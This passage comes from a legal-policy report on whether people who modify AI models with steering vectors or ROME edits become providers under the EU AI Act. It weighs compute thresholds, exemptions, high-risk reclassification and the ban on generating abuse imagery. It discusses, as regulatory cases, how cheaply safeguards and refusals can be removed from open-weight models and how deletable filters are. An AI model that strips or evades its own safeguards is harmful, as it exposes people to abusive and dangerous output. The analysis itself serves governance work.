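- A steering vector made from 2,000 texts of 200 tokens each: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁵) = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations.

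The vector needs almost 40 million times less computation than the threshold. Edits are also far below it. In the EasyEdit comparison, ten ROME edits to a slightly smaller model took 188 seconds. Even at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the graphics processor would have performed 1.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, over a million times fewer than the threshold.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger here, because removing a model's safeguards takes little computation but can greatly change what the model will do. The Commission could in principle still decide that such a change significantly affects systemic risk. Its FAQ makes this less likely, since it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold, but it also says each case needs its own assessment.

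The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should anticipate smaller ones, such as safeguard removal. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) similarly infers that responsibility for modifications below the threshold stays with the original provider. That gives developers of powerful open-weight models a reason to test, before publishing the weights, how easily others can remove the safeguards.

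Orrick describes an exception for modified models that go on the market under the modifier's own name or trademark. This could matter because people who modify models often rename them. However, the Act counts a model as available on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist's free upload of a modified model probably doesn't meet that definition, but a company's sale of access to one in the EU could.

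Companies are also the more practical target for enforcement. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises further guidance from the Commission's AI Office, under which duties may change depending on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system. The office prefers to hold technical discussions, which require an identifiable company, and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

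### Which other duties can apply?

Someone who builds an AI system, such as a chatbot, may have duties for that system even if they aren't the provider of the model it uses. The table below gives the likely position under the AI Act in five typical cases.

| Case | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A researcher weakens a model's refusals for an unpublished study | Outside the Act if research is the sole purpose |
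| A private person uses an altered model at home | No duties under the Act as a user |
| A company steers its customer chatbot to be more polite | Not the model's provider, but customers must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI |
| A company adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants | Provider of a high-risk system |
| A company sells an altered model under its own name | Possibly the model's provider |

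The AI Act's research exemption for work on a product before its release doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, according to the current text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exemption can therefore cover a safety team that steers a model in a laboratory, but not a company that tries out a steering vector on its customers. The separate exemption for private users covers only duties under the Act.

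In the job-applicant example, the purpose matters more than the technique. The law firm Freshfields explains that anyone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The amount of computing power they used makes no difference. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027.

The developers of EasyEdit and similar toolkits probably have no duties under the EU AI Act just for publishing them. The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, and a toolkit generates no output until someone combines it with a model. AI systems released under free and open-source licences are also exempt unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules.

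One of those bans, listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content. Providers must comply by 2 December 2026. Mayer Brown explains that the ban applies to systems designed to generate such material and also to those placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it mainly concerns models that can produce those rather than text-only language models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

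It is unclear whether a measure counts as reasonable if users can easily remove it. For example, the developer of an open-weight image generator might include a filter that anyone can delete from their own copy. If courts required a safeguard that survives users' changes, developers would probably have to remove the relevant material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this the hardest safeguard to undo after release.
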